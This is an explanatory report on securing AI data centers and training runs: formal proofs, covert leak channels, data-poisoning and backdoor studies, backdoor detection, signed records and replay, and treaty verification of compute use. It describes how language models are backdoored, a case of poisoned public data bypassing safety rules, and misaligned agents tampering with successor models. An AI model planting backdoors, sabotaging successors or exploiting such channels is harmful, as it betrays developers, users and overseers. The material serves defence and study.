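Steve Comer of RAND and William Young made similar choices in a March 2026 talk, *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, about protecting an AI data center from state attackers. Their design runs fixed software on custom equipment, has no networking, tolerates delays and interruptions, restricts what people can bring in, and keeps few staff on site. They concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data center has "limited upside."

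RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make its data center design unsuitable for most customers. It recommends such centers for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The design would be a poor fit for a public chatbot that searches the web and gets a new model every few months. The claim that such a center can be built today also needs testing, and RAND recommends detailed design and prototypes as the next step.

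### Why training is harder

A finished model can run on the same software for months, but researchers change training code constantly, and any change to proved code means updating the proof. On seL4, one person needed two or three days to verify a small optimization that took a day to write. If 50 engineers each made one such change a day, a laboratory would need 100 to 150 proof engineers to keep up. Fisher and her coauthors cite a 2006 estimate of fewer than 5,000 formal methods experts worldwide.

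A training cluster also can't easily accept RAND's other restrictions, because it takes in new data and code, and technicians come on site to repair its frequent hardware failures. Nobody can write a complete specification for the trained model, either. An engineer can prove that the optimizer adds numbers correctly, but nobody knows how to state mathematically that a model has learned what its makers intended.

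A laboratory could instead leave the training code unproved and prove the barriers around it correct, as the HACMS researchers did with their Linux partition. This would help protect the weights from theft because stolen data would still have to pass through the gateway. It would do much less against sabotage because the training run itself would be in the unprotected partition. In the drone test, by contrast, the important software was elsewhere and kept running when the attackers wrecked the software in the unprotected partition.

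### Which parts to prove

Fisher and her coauthors advise against trying to verify everything, and against verifying code that already exists. Proofs are easier when engineers write the code and the proof together, because they can choose a design that is simple to reason about. For a training cluster, that gives roughly these priorities:

| Part | What to prove | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Outbound gateway | Every message that leaves has a valid approval | Good, if the laboratory writes it from scratch |
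| Boot code in a root of trust | It never starts code without a valid signature | Good for an open design such as Caliptra, otherwise up to the chip maker |
| Key manager | It releases a key only to a machine that has passed attestation | Good |
| Small operating system kernel | Programs can't reach each other's memory without permission | Done for seL4 on some processors |
| Commercial GPU | One user's work can't read another's | Only the vendor can do it, because the design is secret |
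| Drivers and training frameworks | That they behave correctly in general | Poor, because they are huge and change often |

The components with good prospects of being proved correct resemble ones that researchers have already verified. One team verified 407 lines of code that implement a standard hash function and a related message authentication method. The proof took 14,400 lines, and the code ran as fast as the version in a widely used library. Another team verified a 2,000-line hypervisor in about one person-year.

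Large software is much harder to prove correct. At seL4's estimated $127 per line, writing and proving five million lines would cost about $635 million and take about 4,600 person-years. A company that spends billions on chips could perhaps afford this, but it could not easily find enough people to do the work, and it would have replaced much of the code by the time they finished.

A kernel that has been proved correct still relies on the hardware around it. Network cards write to memory without going through the operating system, so the kernel needs a hardware unit that limits where each device can write. If that unit has a flaw, or an engineer configures it wrongly, a compromised card could overwrite memory that must stay protected for the proof to hold.

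### Will AI make proofs cheap?

AI could change these costs considerably. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro expects AI systems to produce software with proofs of safety "rapidly and cheaply" before long, and calls this a game changer. Experts interviewed for the AI security agenda by Gekker and colleagues ranked formal verification of security properties ninth in importance among the field's priorities. (One of the coauthors helped found a company that could profit from that work, as the paper discloses.)

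Writing proofs is a good task for AI because a laboratory doesn't have to trust the author. A proof checker accepts a correct proof and rejects a wrong one, whether a person or a language model wrote it. Much of the work also takes more labor than insight. In the larger of seL4's two main proofs, 80% of the effort went into establishing invariants.

If AI did nine-tenths of the proof work on a new kernel like seL4, the estimated total would fall from about eight person-years to under three, and most of the remaining work would be designing and writing the kernel. The reduction could matter more for training code, which changes daily and would need its proofs updated each time. But Omohundro's claim is a forecast, and a model that proves many small programs correct might still struggle with a kernel, where Klein and colleagues had to prove more than 150 invariants, most of them interconnected.

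Reusing an existing proof already saves money, even without AI. In 2025, Collins Aerospace reported completing an initial integration of seL4 into aircraft mission software. A laboratory could likewise build its gateway on seL4 and prove correct only the part that checks approvals.

Making proofs easier to produce would not help if the specification were wrong, and the gateway's rule has a gap. It requires every message to have a valid approval but allows approvals to be reused. An attacker on the weight side could take two harmless, approved messages, A and B, and send them repeatedly in an order that encodes stolen data, with A for 0 and B for 1. At 1,000 messages a second, this would leak a 256-bit key in about a quarter of a second. Every message would have a valid approval, and the proof would still be correct. The fix is to give each approval a serial number that the gateway accepts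 only once.

Klein and colleagues recommend proving additional properties of a specification to catch gaps in it, but someone has to think of those properties. If an AI writes both the specification and the proof, people at the laboratory still need to read the specification closely. This is easy for the gateway, whose specification is one sentence, but harder for a system like seL4, whose specification took four person-months to write.

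Proofs also don't cover physical effects that the model leaves out. With the serial numbers in place, an attacker could still choose when to submit each approved message. If he picks one of 1,000 possible milliseconds every second, the timing of each message carries about 10 bits, enough to leak the same key in 26 seconds, though 2 TB of weights would take about 50,000 years. The proof of confidentiality for seL4 excludes such timing channels. The gateway could close this one by sending fixed-size messages at fixed intervals, with filler when there is nothing to report. A bit flip in the gateway's memory could also turn "rejected" into "approved". A proof of a chip's design doesn't rule out a hardware trojan that the factory added later.

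The proof checker could also have a bug. CRA's *The Surprising Security Benefits of End-to-End Formal Proofs* (2018) asks whether verification merely moves trust from the original system to complicated security software. Proof assistants largely avoid this by using a small, well-studied program to check each proof, so the search for the proof can use enormous, unreliable programs, including AI models. Some proofs still depend on software outside the main checker. For example, the proof that seL4's compiled program matches its C code relies on two automatic solvers and a translation tool.

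AI makes a small proof checker more important, because a system that tries millions of candidate proofs could trigger a bug in the checker that no human would. It might also add a false assumption unnoticed, from which it could prove anything. A laboratory that relies on AI-written proofs should run them through a second checker from a different team and have a person read the full list of assumptions.

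## Detecting tampering with a training run

Proofs can secure the barriers around a training run, but training code changes too often for anyone to keep a proof of it up to date. A laboratory therefore needs other ways to detect tampering with the run itself.

A thief copies a model, while a saboteur changes it. He might make it worse at everything, or he might plant a backdoor, hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger such as a particular phrase. An egress limit doesn't stop him, because he has nothing to carry out. He can get in at six points, listed here in the order of a run:

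1. **Raw data.** Training data includes text from the public web, so anyone who can publish a page can try to add to it.
2. **Filters.** These programs remove spam and suspicious text. A saboteur who weakens one lets his own material through.
3. **Training code and libraries.** A laboratory's own code relies on many outside packages.
4. **Checkpoints.** A saboteur can replace a saved copy of the model before the run resumes from it.
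5. **The arithmetic.** Altered firmware can change results even if the data and code are correct.
6. **The served weights.** Someone can swap the model after it has passed its tests.

The first requires no access to the company, and neither does the third if the saboteur tampers with an outside package.

### How little poison it takes

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch to find out how much poisoned data an attacker needs. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and the largest were trained on about 260 billion tokens, or 20 per parameter. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data, each containing a trigger followed by random tokens. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every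 size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and otherwise behaved normally.

Earlier work assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would be 260 million tokens for the largest model. The 250 documents contained only 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of that model's training data.

A backdoor that makes a model output gibberish is very simple, though, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether it survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

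Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more harmful behavior in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned 0.1% of the data for models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then trained the models on clean data to work as agents that type commands into a computer. The backdoor made an agent download and run an attacker's program in response to a file path containing a certain company's name. Given 32 attempts at each task, the largest agent ran the program at least once on 92.7% of tasks, compared with 13.1% for the smallest. Ordinary tests of ability did not reveal the backdoor.

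But 0.1% of that data was about 500,000 documents. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent succeeded on about 10% of tasks. With only 2,500 documents, it succeeded on 1.4%, though that result comes from a single training run. Training a model to take a harmful action may therefore require far more poisoned documents than training it to produce gibberish.

The near-constant number of poisoned examples doesn't hold for every attack either. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) poisoned fine-tuning data, the smaller set that shapes a model's behavior after its main training, to give models a hidden liking for a country or person. Their attack depended on the share of poisoned examples, so an attacker would have to control much of the dataset. Filters failed to remove the poison even when given an exact description of the attack.

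Later clean training sometimes removes a backdoor, but a laboratory can't count on it to remove one it doesn't know about. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean training on preferred answers switched off a backdoor from an earlier stage of fine-tuning. The same kind of training left the backdoor planted by Hu and colleagues almost unchanged. This may be because the first backdoor affected when a model refuses requests, which the clean training also addressed, while the second concerned computer commands.

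Filtering the data is also harder than it sounds. If a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned documents and an attacker needs 250 to get through, he has to publish

250 ÷ 0.001 = 250,000 documents.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, make a similar calculation for a model trained on 100 trillion tokens and find that the poison would still be only about 0.0003% of the data. At their figure of 1,150 tokens per document, the data would contain about 87 billion documents. If the filter also wrongly flagged 1% of the clean ones, only about one flagged document in 3,500 would be poisoned. Nobody could review all the flagged documents by hand, so the laboratory would have to throw away a trillion tokens of mostly good text.

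### Looking for a backdoor afterwards

The alternative is to examine the finished model. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced the TrojAI program for this purpose in 2019. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes the two main methods that emerged. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast but works less well on large models. Trigger inversion works backward to reconstruct the input that sets off the hidden behavior. It needs more computing power and was arguably the program's most successful method.

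In one test on language models, detectors from four teams separated poisoned models from clean ones perfectly. Every backdoor in that test worked more than 95% of the time. The evaluators then tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, and the worst results were close to random guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, and in another test, on question-answering models, most detectors did almost as well on weaker backdoors as on stronger ones. Still, an attacker may be content with an unreliable backdoor, because one that works once in 100 attempts has a 95% chance of working at least once in 300.

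The evaluators also trained simple classifiers to recognize a backdoor from a model's internal activity. These scored 0.935 on average, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the training examples contained the trigger, so the method can only detect backdoors that are already known.

Clean models also cause false alarms, because they sometimes learn misleading shortcuts that look like backdoors. Reese and colleagues say that completely removing a backdoor without damaging the model remains unsolved, and they list models with more than 7 billion parameters among the gaps in the program. A laboratory that ran these detectors on a frontier model and found nothing would have only weak evidence that the model was clean.

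### Keeping signed records

Tampering is hard to detect from a finished model alone, so a laboratory needs evidence from the run itself. For the training data, this is a signed manifest that lists each file's hash, source and collection date, and the filters it passed. A single hash of the whole list identifies the dataset and changes if anyone adds or alters a document. Storing the files on write-once drives makes them harder to alter. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a similar record of a complete run, which includes a cryptographic commitment to the dataset, hashes of the starting and final weights, and the seed for random choices.

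To check the filters, Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting documents that the filters are known to catch. If a filter normally misses about one in 1,000 of these documents but now misses ten, someone may have weakened it. This test won't reveal a filter that makes an exception for one attacker's trigger, so people also have to review the filter's code.

Outside code needs a record too, as an attack in late 2022 showed. An attacker uploaded a package called torchtriton to PyPI, the main public collection of Python software. PyTorch, a widely used framework for training models, had a component with the same name on its own server. Python's installation tool gave priority to the public version, so people who installed a test release of PyTorch got the fake. It sent usernames, system settings and private files to the attacker, according to *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain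 Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025). Code with that much access could also have altered a training run.

A laboratory can block this attack by installing packages only from its own store and rejecting any file whose hash isn't on a signed list. These measures would not have stopped an attacker who used a flaw that researchers found in the build system of TensorFlow, another framework. The attacker could have created malicious official releases, and the laboratory might have added their hashes to its list. For its most important packages, a laboratory should review the source code and build the software itself.

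Model files can also contain malicious code. In early 2024, more than 100 malicious models were found on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. They used Pickle, a file format that can run code when someone opens the file. Checkpoints should therefore use a format that can hold only data.

The cluster should hash and sign each checkpoint when saving it, and refuse to resume from a file that doesn't match its signed hash. The same check should apply when a failed replica recovers by copying its state from healthy ones, or a saboteur could supply false weights during the transfer.

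None of these records helps if one person can change the data and sign a new manifest. Two people should have to approve every change to the datasets, filters, code and training settings. Banerjee and Aarne warn that executives can often override security controls, so this rule has to apply to executives too. They also count misaligned AI agents as potential saboteurs, because a model that helps build its successor could tamper with it. Two copies of the same model should therefore not count as two reviewers.

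### Replaying part of the run

A signed record states what the cluster was supposed to do. To check that it did, an isolated server can load a saved checkpoint, repeat the recorded steps with the recorded data and code, and compare the hash of the result with the recorded hash. The laboratory should choose which steps to repeat at random, and only after the record is final, so that a saboteur can't know which ones to leave alone.

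If the server replays a fraction *f* of the steps, the chance that it catches at least one of *k* altered steps is

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ.

| Altered steps | Chance if 1% of steps are replayed | Chance if 10% are replayed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 100 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 95% | over 99.9% |

Suppose a saboteur adds one poisoned document to each of 250 training steps without listing them in the signed manifest. Replaying a random 1% of the steps has a 92% chance of detecting the tampering. If the manifest does list the documents, replay finds nothing, because the run matches the record. Replay can show that the laboratory used the declared data and code, but not that they were clean.

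The table assumes the server can pick single steps independently, but each replay has to start from a checkpoint. If the cluster saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, as Meta's does, the server replays segments of 100 steps. A saboteur who alters 300 steps in a row may affect only three segments. Replaying 1% of the segments would catch the saboteur 3% of the time, and a 95% chance of detection would require replaying 63% of the run.

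Saving the weights at every step would solve this but take too much storage. A 90-day run at 20 seconds a step has about 389,000 steps, so for a trillion-parameter model the weights alone would fill 778,000 terabytes. It takes less storage to supplement the random segments with suspicious ones, such as those that follow a repair or contain an unusually large change in the weights.

#### Getting the same answer twice

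Comparing hashes works only if an honest replay gives exactly the same bits. Ordinary training does not guarantee this, because the order of additions can vary between runs and affects the rounding. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because each sum rounds back down, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. Each training step starts from the result of the last, so a tiny difference can grow. If the laboratory accepts near matches to allow for this, a saboteur could make small changes without being detected.

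Researchers have achieved exact replay on smaller models. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a language model whose entire main training run can be reproduced bit for bit on ordinary processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Apple chips. The project published checkpoints 100 steps apart, and anyone can replay any step on a consumer computer. However, the central matrix calculations run several times slower than usual.

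*ReplayAudit* (2026) reports a much smaller slowdown, with steps taking about 9% to 13% longer. It describes an exact replay of 2,100 fine-tuning steps on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. On a $3 billion cluster that lasts four years, the same slowdown would cost roughly $60 million to $86 million a year. Replaying 1% of the work would add about $7.5 million a year, so most of the cost comes from making the run reproducible.

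A frontier run would be harder to reproduce because it uses far more chips, so failures are frequent. When a replica fails and the others continue without it, the step uses less data than planned, so the record must include which replicas contributed to each step. The laboratory has more reason to trust its own logging system than a foreign verifier would, though.

### Checking the model that customers get

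After training, two people should approve the hash of the final weights. The machines that serve the model can compare their copy's hash with the approved one when they load the weights and at regular intervals afterward. They should also check the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every request, because a saboteur could hide a trigger there.

Companies often convert a model to lower-precision numbers before serving it, which changes the hash and complicates the comparison. The conversion can also activate a backdoor. Smith and Ingram cite research in which the small errors from conversion serve as the trigger. The laboratory should therefore make the conversion reproducible and sign the result. It should also run its safety tests on the converted model, because tests on the original could miss the backdoor.

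A matching hash also doesn't prove that the GPUs used those weights to answer a request. The laboratory can check this by recomputing a random sample of answers, as Rinberg and colleagues proposed for detecting stolen weights. Exact arithmetic would make such checks stricter. In *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026), a model with half a billion parameters gave identical results on an Apple chip and an AMD server processor. The model is tiny by current standards, and the result covers only inference.

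### Telling sabotage from a faulty chip

Replay will sometimes find a mismatch that no attacker caused, because a faulty chip can make errors without reporting them, which is called silent data corruption. Meta's Llama 3 run had six interruptions from this cause in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have about 60 in a 90-day run. The true number of faults is probably higher, because the count includes only those that someone noticed.

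Comparing hashes of the model replicas takes little compute. The replicas should all be identical after each step, so if one has a different hash, something went wrong on that replica. This check misses an error that enters a gradient before the GPUs add their gradients together, because the sum carries the error into every replica equally. Replaying the step on a different server can catch such an error.

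When replay does find a mismatch, repeating the calculation on the original server helps to narrow down the cause:

| Replay on another server | Repeat on the original server | Likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| Differs from the record | Matches the other server | A one-off fault, or someone altered the record or the original run |
| Differs from the record | Repeats the recorded result | A permanently faulty chip, or altered firmware or software on that server |
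| Differs from the record | Gives a third result | An unstable chip, or arithmetic that isn't fully reproducible |

These results don't settle whether someone acted deliberately. If the original server keeps giving the wrong answer, engineers can reinstall its software and firmware from trusted copies. An error that persists after that suggests a faulty chip. If reinstalling removes the error, the server warrants a security investigation. Hardware faults also tend to recur on particular machines, such as the seven servers behind Meta's numerical faults. Mismatches that occur on many unrelated servers but always involve the same dataset or code change look more like sabotage or a mistake in the record.

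With 60 faults in a run, replaying 1% of it would reveal fewer than one faulty step on average. Mismatches would therefore be rare enough for a laboratory to investigate every one. It should do so even when a bad chip seems the obvious explanation, because a saboteur would want investigators to blame the chip.

### Is integrity neglected?

Banerjee and Aarne argue that integrity gets too little attention compared with secrecy and availability. Outages cost companies money, so the market already rewards availability. RAND's framework of attackers and security levels covers secrecy, but there is no equivalent for integrity.

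Their argument is weaker if it means that few people study the problem. TrojAI ran for years with many research teams, and the work by Souly and colleagues involved the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic. Some measures against theft, such as the SL5 standard's rules on two-person authorization, signed code and screening of outside data, also make sabotage harder. Companies also have a commercial reason to keep faults and saboteurs from ruining an expensive model.

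The threat is also uncertain. Banerjee and Aarne consider attacks that merely make a model less capable unlikely at present, though they expect that to change if AI becomes central to weapons. Their main real-world example of a backdoor is the work of one person, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator. They report that Pliny placed text in public code repositories in 2025, that it ended up in the training data of DeepSeek's R1 model, and that this let users bypass the model's safety rules. This shows that poisoning through public data can work, but it provides little evidence of how often states attempt it.

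A laboratory could follow every rule for keeping its weights secret and still train on poisoned web pages, because limits on outgoing data don't control what comes in. The detectors that TrojAI tested don't cover frontier models, and the exact replays described here have only covered models of up to 14 billion parameters. Laboratories could fix part of this now by keeping signed records of their data, code and checkpoints, which costs far less than making a whole run reproducible. Those records have to exist before anyone suspects sabotage, because a manifest written after the run can't prove what the model was trained on.

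## Showing outsiders what a cluster is used for

Signed records of data, code and checkpoints can convince a laboratory that nobody tampered with its training run. They prove much less to a regulator or a rival government, because the laboratory wrote the records and holds the signing keys.

Outsiders would want stronger proof for compute governance, which means regulating AI through the chips it needs. Chips are easier to regulate than code or ideas because few companies make them, and a frontier model needs tens of thousands of them in buildings that are hard to hide. But a count of chips doesn't show what they are used for. The same cluster can serve a tested model one week and train an untested one the next, so enforcing a rule about either activity depends on being able to check what the cluster is doing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements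 on AI* that states may also refuse to limit their own AI development if they can't tell whether others are limiting theirs.

A cluster's owner is the victim of theft and sabotage, but it might cheat when showing outsiders what the cluster is used for. The owner (the prover) chooses the guards, writes the logs and can open any server for as long as it likes. The owner, in turn, has no reason to trust the inspector (the verifier), since a rival state that examined the cluster might try to copy the weights.

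### What an inspector has to establish

Baker and colleagues, whose RAND working paper draws on 18 expert interviews, divide the problem into four parts:

1. The owner's account of each declared job is accurate. If a company says it trained a model on certain data with certain code, it did.
2. The declared models, data and code have the required properties. For example, the model passed a test of whether it helps people build weapons.
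3. The declared clusters did nothing else.
4. Nobody has a hidden cluster, or a large scattered collection of chips that could do the same work.

The third part is easy to underestimate. If an operator honestly accounts for 85% of a 100,000-GPU cluster, 15,000 GPUs remain unexplained, nearly as many as Meta used to train Llama 3.

The proposal covers only work that uses thousands of high-end chips for months, so it would not affect most universities and small companies. It has six layers of evidence, each meant to be enough by itself once fully developed. Three are technical: security features in the chips, taps on the network between them, and sensors such as power meters. An inspector can use a power meter to compare the site's actual electricity use with what the declared jobs should have used. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and ordinary espionage. These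 could start soon because they need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a small, loyal group. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

### Evidence from the chip itself

The best place to record what an accelerator computes is on the chip itself. With secure boot and confidential computing, its firmware could log the hashes of the code and weights it loads and sign the log with a key installed at the factory. An inspector would collect the signed logs from every chip and check that together they match the declared jobs. A stricter version would block the chip from running work that breaks the rules.

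With flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs), a separate device next to the accelerator intercepts data passing between chips and compares it with the declared use. Some versions could be added to existing chips, but the strongest need redesigned hardware around the chip.

Signed certificates are vulnerable to a cheating cluster owner, who has daily physical access to the chips. Attacks such as TEE.fail can use that access to extract attestation keys from server processors. With a key, the owner can sign a certificate for work that never happened.

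Two rival states also have to agree on a chip to trust. A Chinese inspector would have to believe that NVIDIA and its factory hid nothing in the chip, and an American inspector would have to believe the same of Huawei. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* recommends that the field largely stop trying to build accelerators both sides can trust. Nuclear arms control researchers tried something similar for three decades and, by Cankaya's account, succeeded only with extremely simple chips. On-chip evidence makes more sense between parties that already share a supplier and a legal system, such as an American laboratory and an American regulator.

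### Recording everything at the gateway

The alternative is to monitor the cables. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), a research paper published at Oxford, proposes a gateway that records all traffic in and out of a site without showing it to the inspector.

Suppose a company declares that its 200,000 GPUs only serve a tested model to customers. In fact, it uses some of them to run an untested model for its government and sends the results out disguised as customer answers. The scheme would catch it like this:

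1. Every cable between the cluster and the outside world runs through the gateway. It sits just behind the machines that decrypt customers' requests, so it handles readable data.
2. The gateway overwrites the parts of each packet where the company could hide a message, such as port numbers and padding. It then releases the packets on a fixed schedule, which limits what their timing can convey.
3. It hashes the contents in groups and sends the inspector only the hashes. The company stores the contents.
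4. Weeks later, the inspector picks some hashes at random. The company has to put the matching data into a sealed evaluation facility. If it can't produce the data, or the data has a different hash, it has failed.
5. The facility runs the declared model on the recorded requests and compares the answers. The tested model would not have written what the untested one wrote, so the disguised answers don't match.

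As with replayed training steps, the inspector picks the sample only after the company can no longer change its records.

#### How two enemies share one device

The gateway relies on passive optical splitters so that neither side has to trust any processor in it that the other side supplied. These splitters contain no logic to tamper with, and the simplest are glass fibers fused together so that light from one continues into two. A splitter on the line to the inspector gives the company its own copy of everything sent, so it can recompute the hashes and confirm that no customer data went with them. The company may also delay and re-send the hashes to remove signals hidden in their timing. Another splitter lets the inspector's device check that the company did not change the hashes.

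Some of the overwritten fields need random values, because predictable ones would let outsiders hijack connections. If either side chose those values, it could hide a message in them. So each side first commits to a string of bits and then reveals it, and the gateway combines the two. If the company's string is 1011 and the inspector's is 0110, the result has a 1 wherever they differ:

1011 XOR 0110 = 1101.

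The result is random as long as one side chose its string at random, and the earlier commitment prevents either side from changing its string after seeing the other's.

#### What could still get out

Cankaya and colleagues estimate how much a cheating company could still send. The table gives their worst cases, before the remedies:

| Hidden channel | Capacity | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Small choices in the wording of answers | 40 Mbit/s for 200,000 GPUs | Exactly repeatable answers |
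| Number of packets in each hundredth of a second | 1.9 kbit/s for a 100 Gbit/s link | A fixed number for every connection |
| Answers cut short by pretended failures | About 1 kbit a day for 200,000 GPUs | Watching the failure rate, or adding fake failures |

A company could also encode data in the order of packets from different connections. This channel might carry a great deal of data, so the gateway has to set the packet order itself.

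The wording of answers matters most. Replay has to accept small differences caused by rounding, which Cankaya and colleagues put at about 0.1 bits per token. At full output, the cluster could leak

200,000 GPUs × 2,000 tokens per second × 0.1 bits = 40 Mbit/s,

enough to send a 1 TB model in 2.3 days. If the inspector could repeat every answer exactly, this channel would almost disappear. Cankaya and colleagues cite software that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2026, which gives the same answer however the server groups its requests, supposedly with little loss of speed.

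A perfect gateway would make the results of hidden computation hard to export, but it would not prevent the computation itself. Short results could still get out. For example, a 256-bit cryptographic key could be leaked through faked failures in about six hours. A model trained in secret could also be used inside the cluster without ever being exported. An inspector therefore needs some way to account for what the GPUs were doing, such as taps on the internal network or power readings.

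The gateway has been simulated but not built. The simulation handled about 39 Mbit/s, while a single link at the edge of a data center typically runs at 100 Gbit/s, though other groups have built similar packet-scrubbing hardware at that speed. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. They consider storage a negligible part of a data center's cost. At 200 bytes of packaging per token, the worst case is about 6,900 TB a day, but most of that is repetitive text that compresses well.

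These estimates cover inference. A training cluster sends out far less data, so the gateway would have less to record, but training is harder to replay exactly.

### Checking the records in a sealed room

The sampled data still has to go somewhere that neither side can abuse. Cankaya's system overview describes a complete inspection system built around network taps. The overview is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. The design assumes the worst case, in which the prover and the verifier are each a government conspiring with all its companies.

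Evaluation takes place in an air-gapped room at the prover's site, so confidential data never leaves, even in encrypted form. The inspector's challenge comes in through a one-way link. Each side has its own computer in the room, and both computers reassemble the data, check it against the hashes, replay the work and screen it for violations. A verdict goes out only if their results match, and it would usually be little more than a list of the hashes they checked.

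Disagreement blocks the verdict, but it can also leak information, because an inspector's computer could deliberately give a wrong answer to signal one bit about the data it had processed. The two sides would therefore agree on how many faults would trigger an investigation.

The draft also includes optional memory checks. The system would commit to hashes of the accelerators' memory contents, and the inspector could later challenge those hashes in the same way as network traffic. These checks would provide a second, independent source of evidence and could expose a hidden job that sends nothing out.

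Cheats and inspectors face a different contest from thieves and guards. A thief can fail a hundred times and succeed once, but a state that breaks a treaty in secret has to stay hidden every time. Cheating doesn't pay if

chance of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating.

If a state would lose 20 times as much by getting caught as it could gain by cheating, any chance of detection above 5% is enough to deter it. The formula is less reassuring if the state believes that winning the race would put it beyond punishment, because then no realistic penalty outweighs the gain.

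A mismatch also has to count as evidence of cheating, but a party that cheated would blame a faulty chip, as a saboteur would. If the inspector treated every error as a violation, the agreement would soon collapse. Cankaya cites the false assessment of Iraq's weapons as a warning and says the parties must agree in advance on how to investigate, but does not specify a procedure.

The target cost is below 10% of the price of the monitored hardware and ideally below 1%. For a $3 billion cluster, those limits are $300 million and $30 million. Cankaya wants the system to work with existing chips and be ready within weeks or months. Nobody has tested these goals, which depend on guards, cameras and radio sensors to make sure no cable bypasses the taps.

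### Zero-knowledge proofs

Cryptography might one day replace the sealed room. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. For one training step, the statement would be:

Running the training code with hash *K* on the checkpoint with hash *C* and the data with hash *D* gives the checkpoint with hash *E*.

The inspector would receive the four hashes and the proof, and could check the proof on a computer at home. Neither side would need access to the other's hardware for that check, and the weights would stay secret.

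The difficulty is that proving a computation takes far more work than doing it. The prover has to turn every multiplication into equations over whole numbers, including the exact way the GPU rounded the result. Suppose a proof took 10,000 times as much computing as the step it covers. A 90-day run has about 389,000 steps, so 1% of the run's computing equals the computing for about 3,890 steps, which is too little to prove even one.

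Even if zero-knowledge proofs took less computation, they would leave gaps. A proof about one job doesn't show what the other GPUs were doing, so an inspector would still need network taps or another way to account for them. Some rules also concern the content of a conversation, such as whether a user was planning a fraud. If an AI model classifies the conversation, the prover has to prove that model's computation too. Cankaya treats zero-knowledge proofs as a backup plan, to adopt if they mature.

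### Locating chips from a distance

None of these methods finds a cluster that its owner never declared. Satellite images can reveal a site that draws hundreds of megawatts, but they are less likely to reveal smaller sites filled with smuggled chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, the non-profit C4ADS linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US and Singaporean authorities are investigating over suspected chip diversion. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. At $30,000 per accelerator, $4.6 billion would buy about 150,000.

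A location check uses the speed of light. A reference server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its built-in key and returns it, and the server times the exchange. Light covers about 200 km of fiber in a millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways, so

maximum distance = 100 km × round trip in milliseconds.

If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, it is at most 200 km away. Beijing is about 4,500 km from Singapore, so a response from there would take at least 45 milliseconds. Measurements from several servers narrow the chip's possible location further, as El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) explains.

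A smuggler can delay a chip's answer but can't speed it up, so the test can prove that the chip is near a server but not that it is far away. Some radio links are faster than fiber because their signals travel through air at about 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious inspector would allow 150 km for each millisecond of the round trip. Processing time lengthens the round trip, which enlarges the area where the chip could be. The test is precise enough to tell Malaysia from China, but it is less useful near Hanoi, which is only about 150 km from the Chinese border.

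A smuggler who extracted a chip's key could keep the key on a computer near the reference server and take the chip anywhere. It would be simpler to disconnect the chip. A chip that stops responding isn't proof of smuggling, since honest customers also store and disconnect chips, but it gives inspectors a reason to visit.

People debating smuggling tend to overlook air-gapped clusters, which are a harder case. Chips in a weight enclave can't respond to a server on the internet. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell a laboratory that followed the SL5 standard from a smuggler who had disconnected his machines, unless inspectors put a sealed reference server inside the site or counted the chips in person.

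#### What NVIDIA offers

NVIDIA introduced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as a tool for managing data centers. Customers install it on their own servers. According to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách*, the tool collects each GPU's power use, temperature and network delay, signs the data with a certificate built into the chip and sends it to NVIDIA's verification service. Converge Digest reports that the tool also checks the GPU's firmware, and that NVIDIA has published the code for the part that customers install.

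On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA said it would require neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use the Fleet Intelligence tool (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The tool covered more than 100,000 GPUs by then, about as many as one large cluster contains. NVIDIA also promised physical checks after delivery but disclosed no penalties, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

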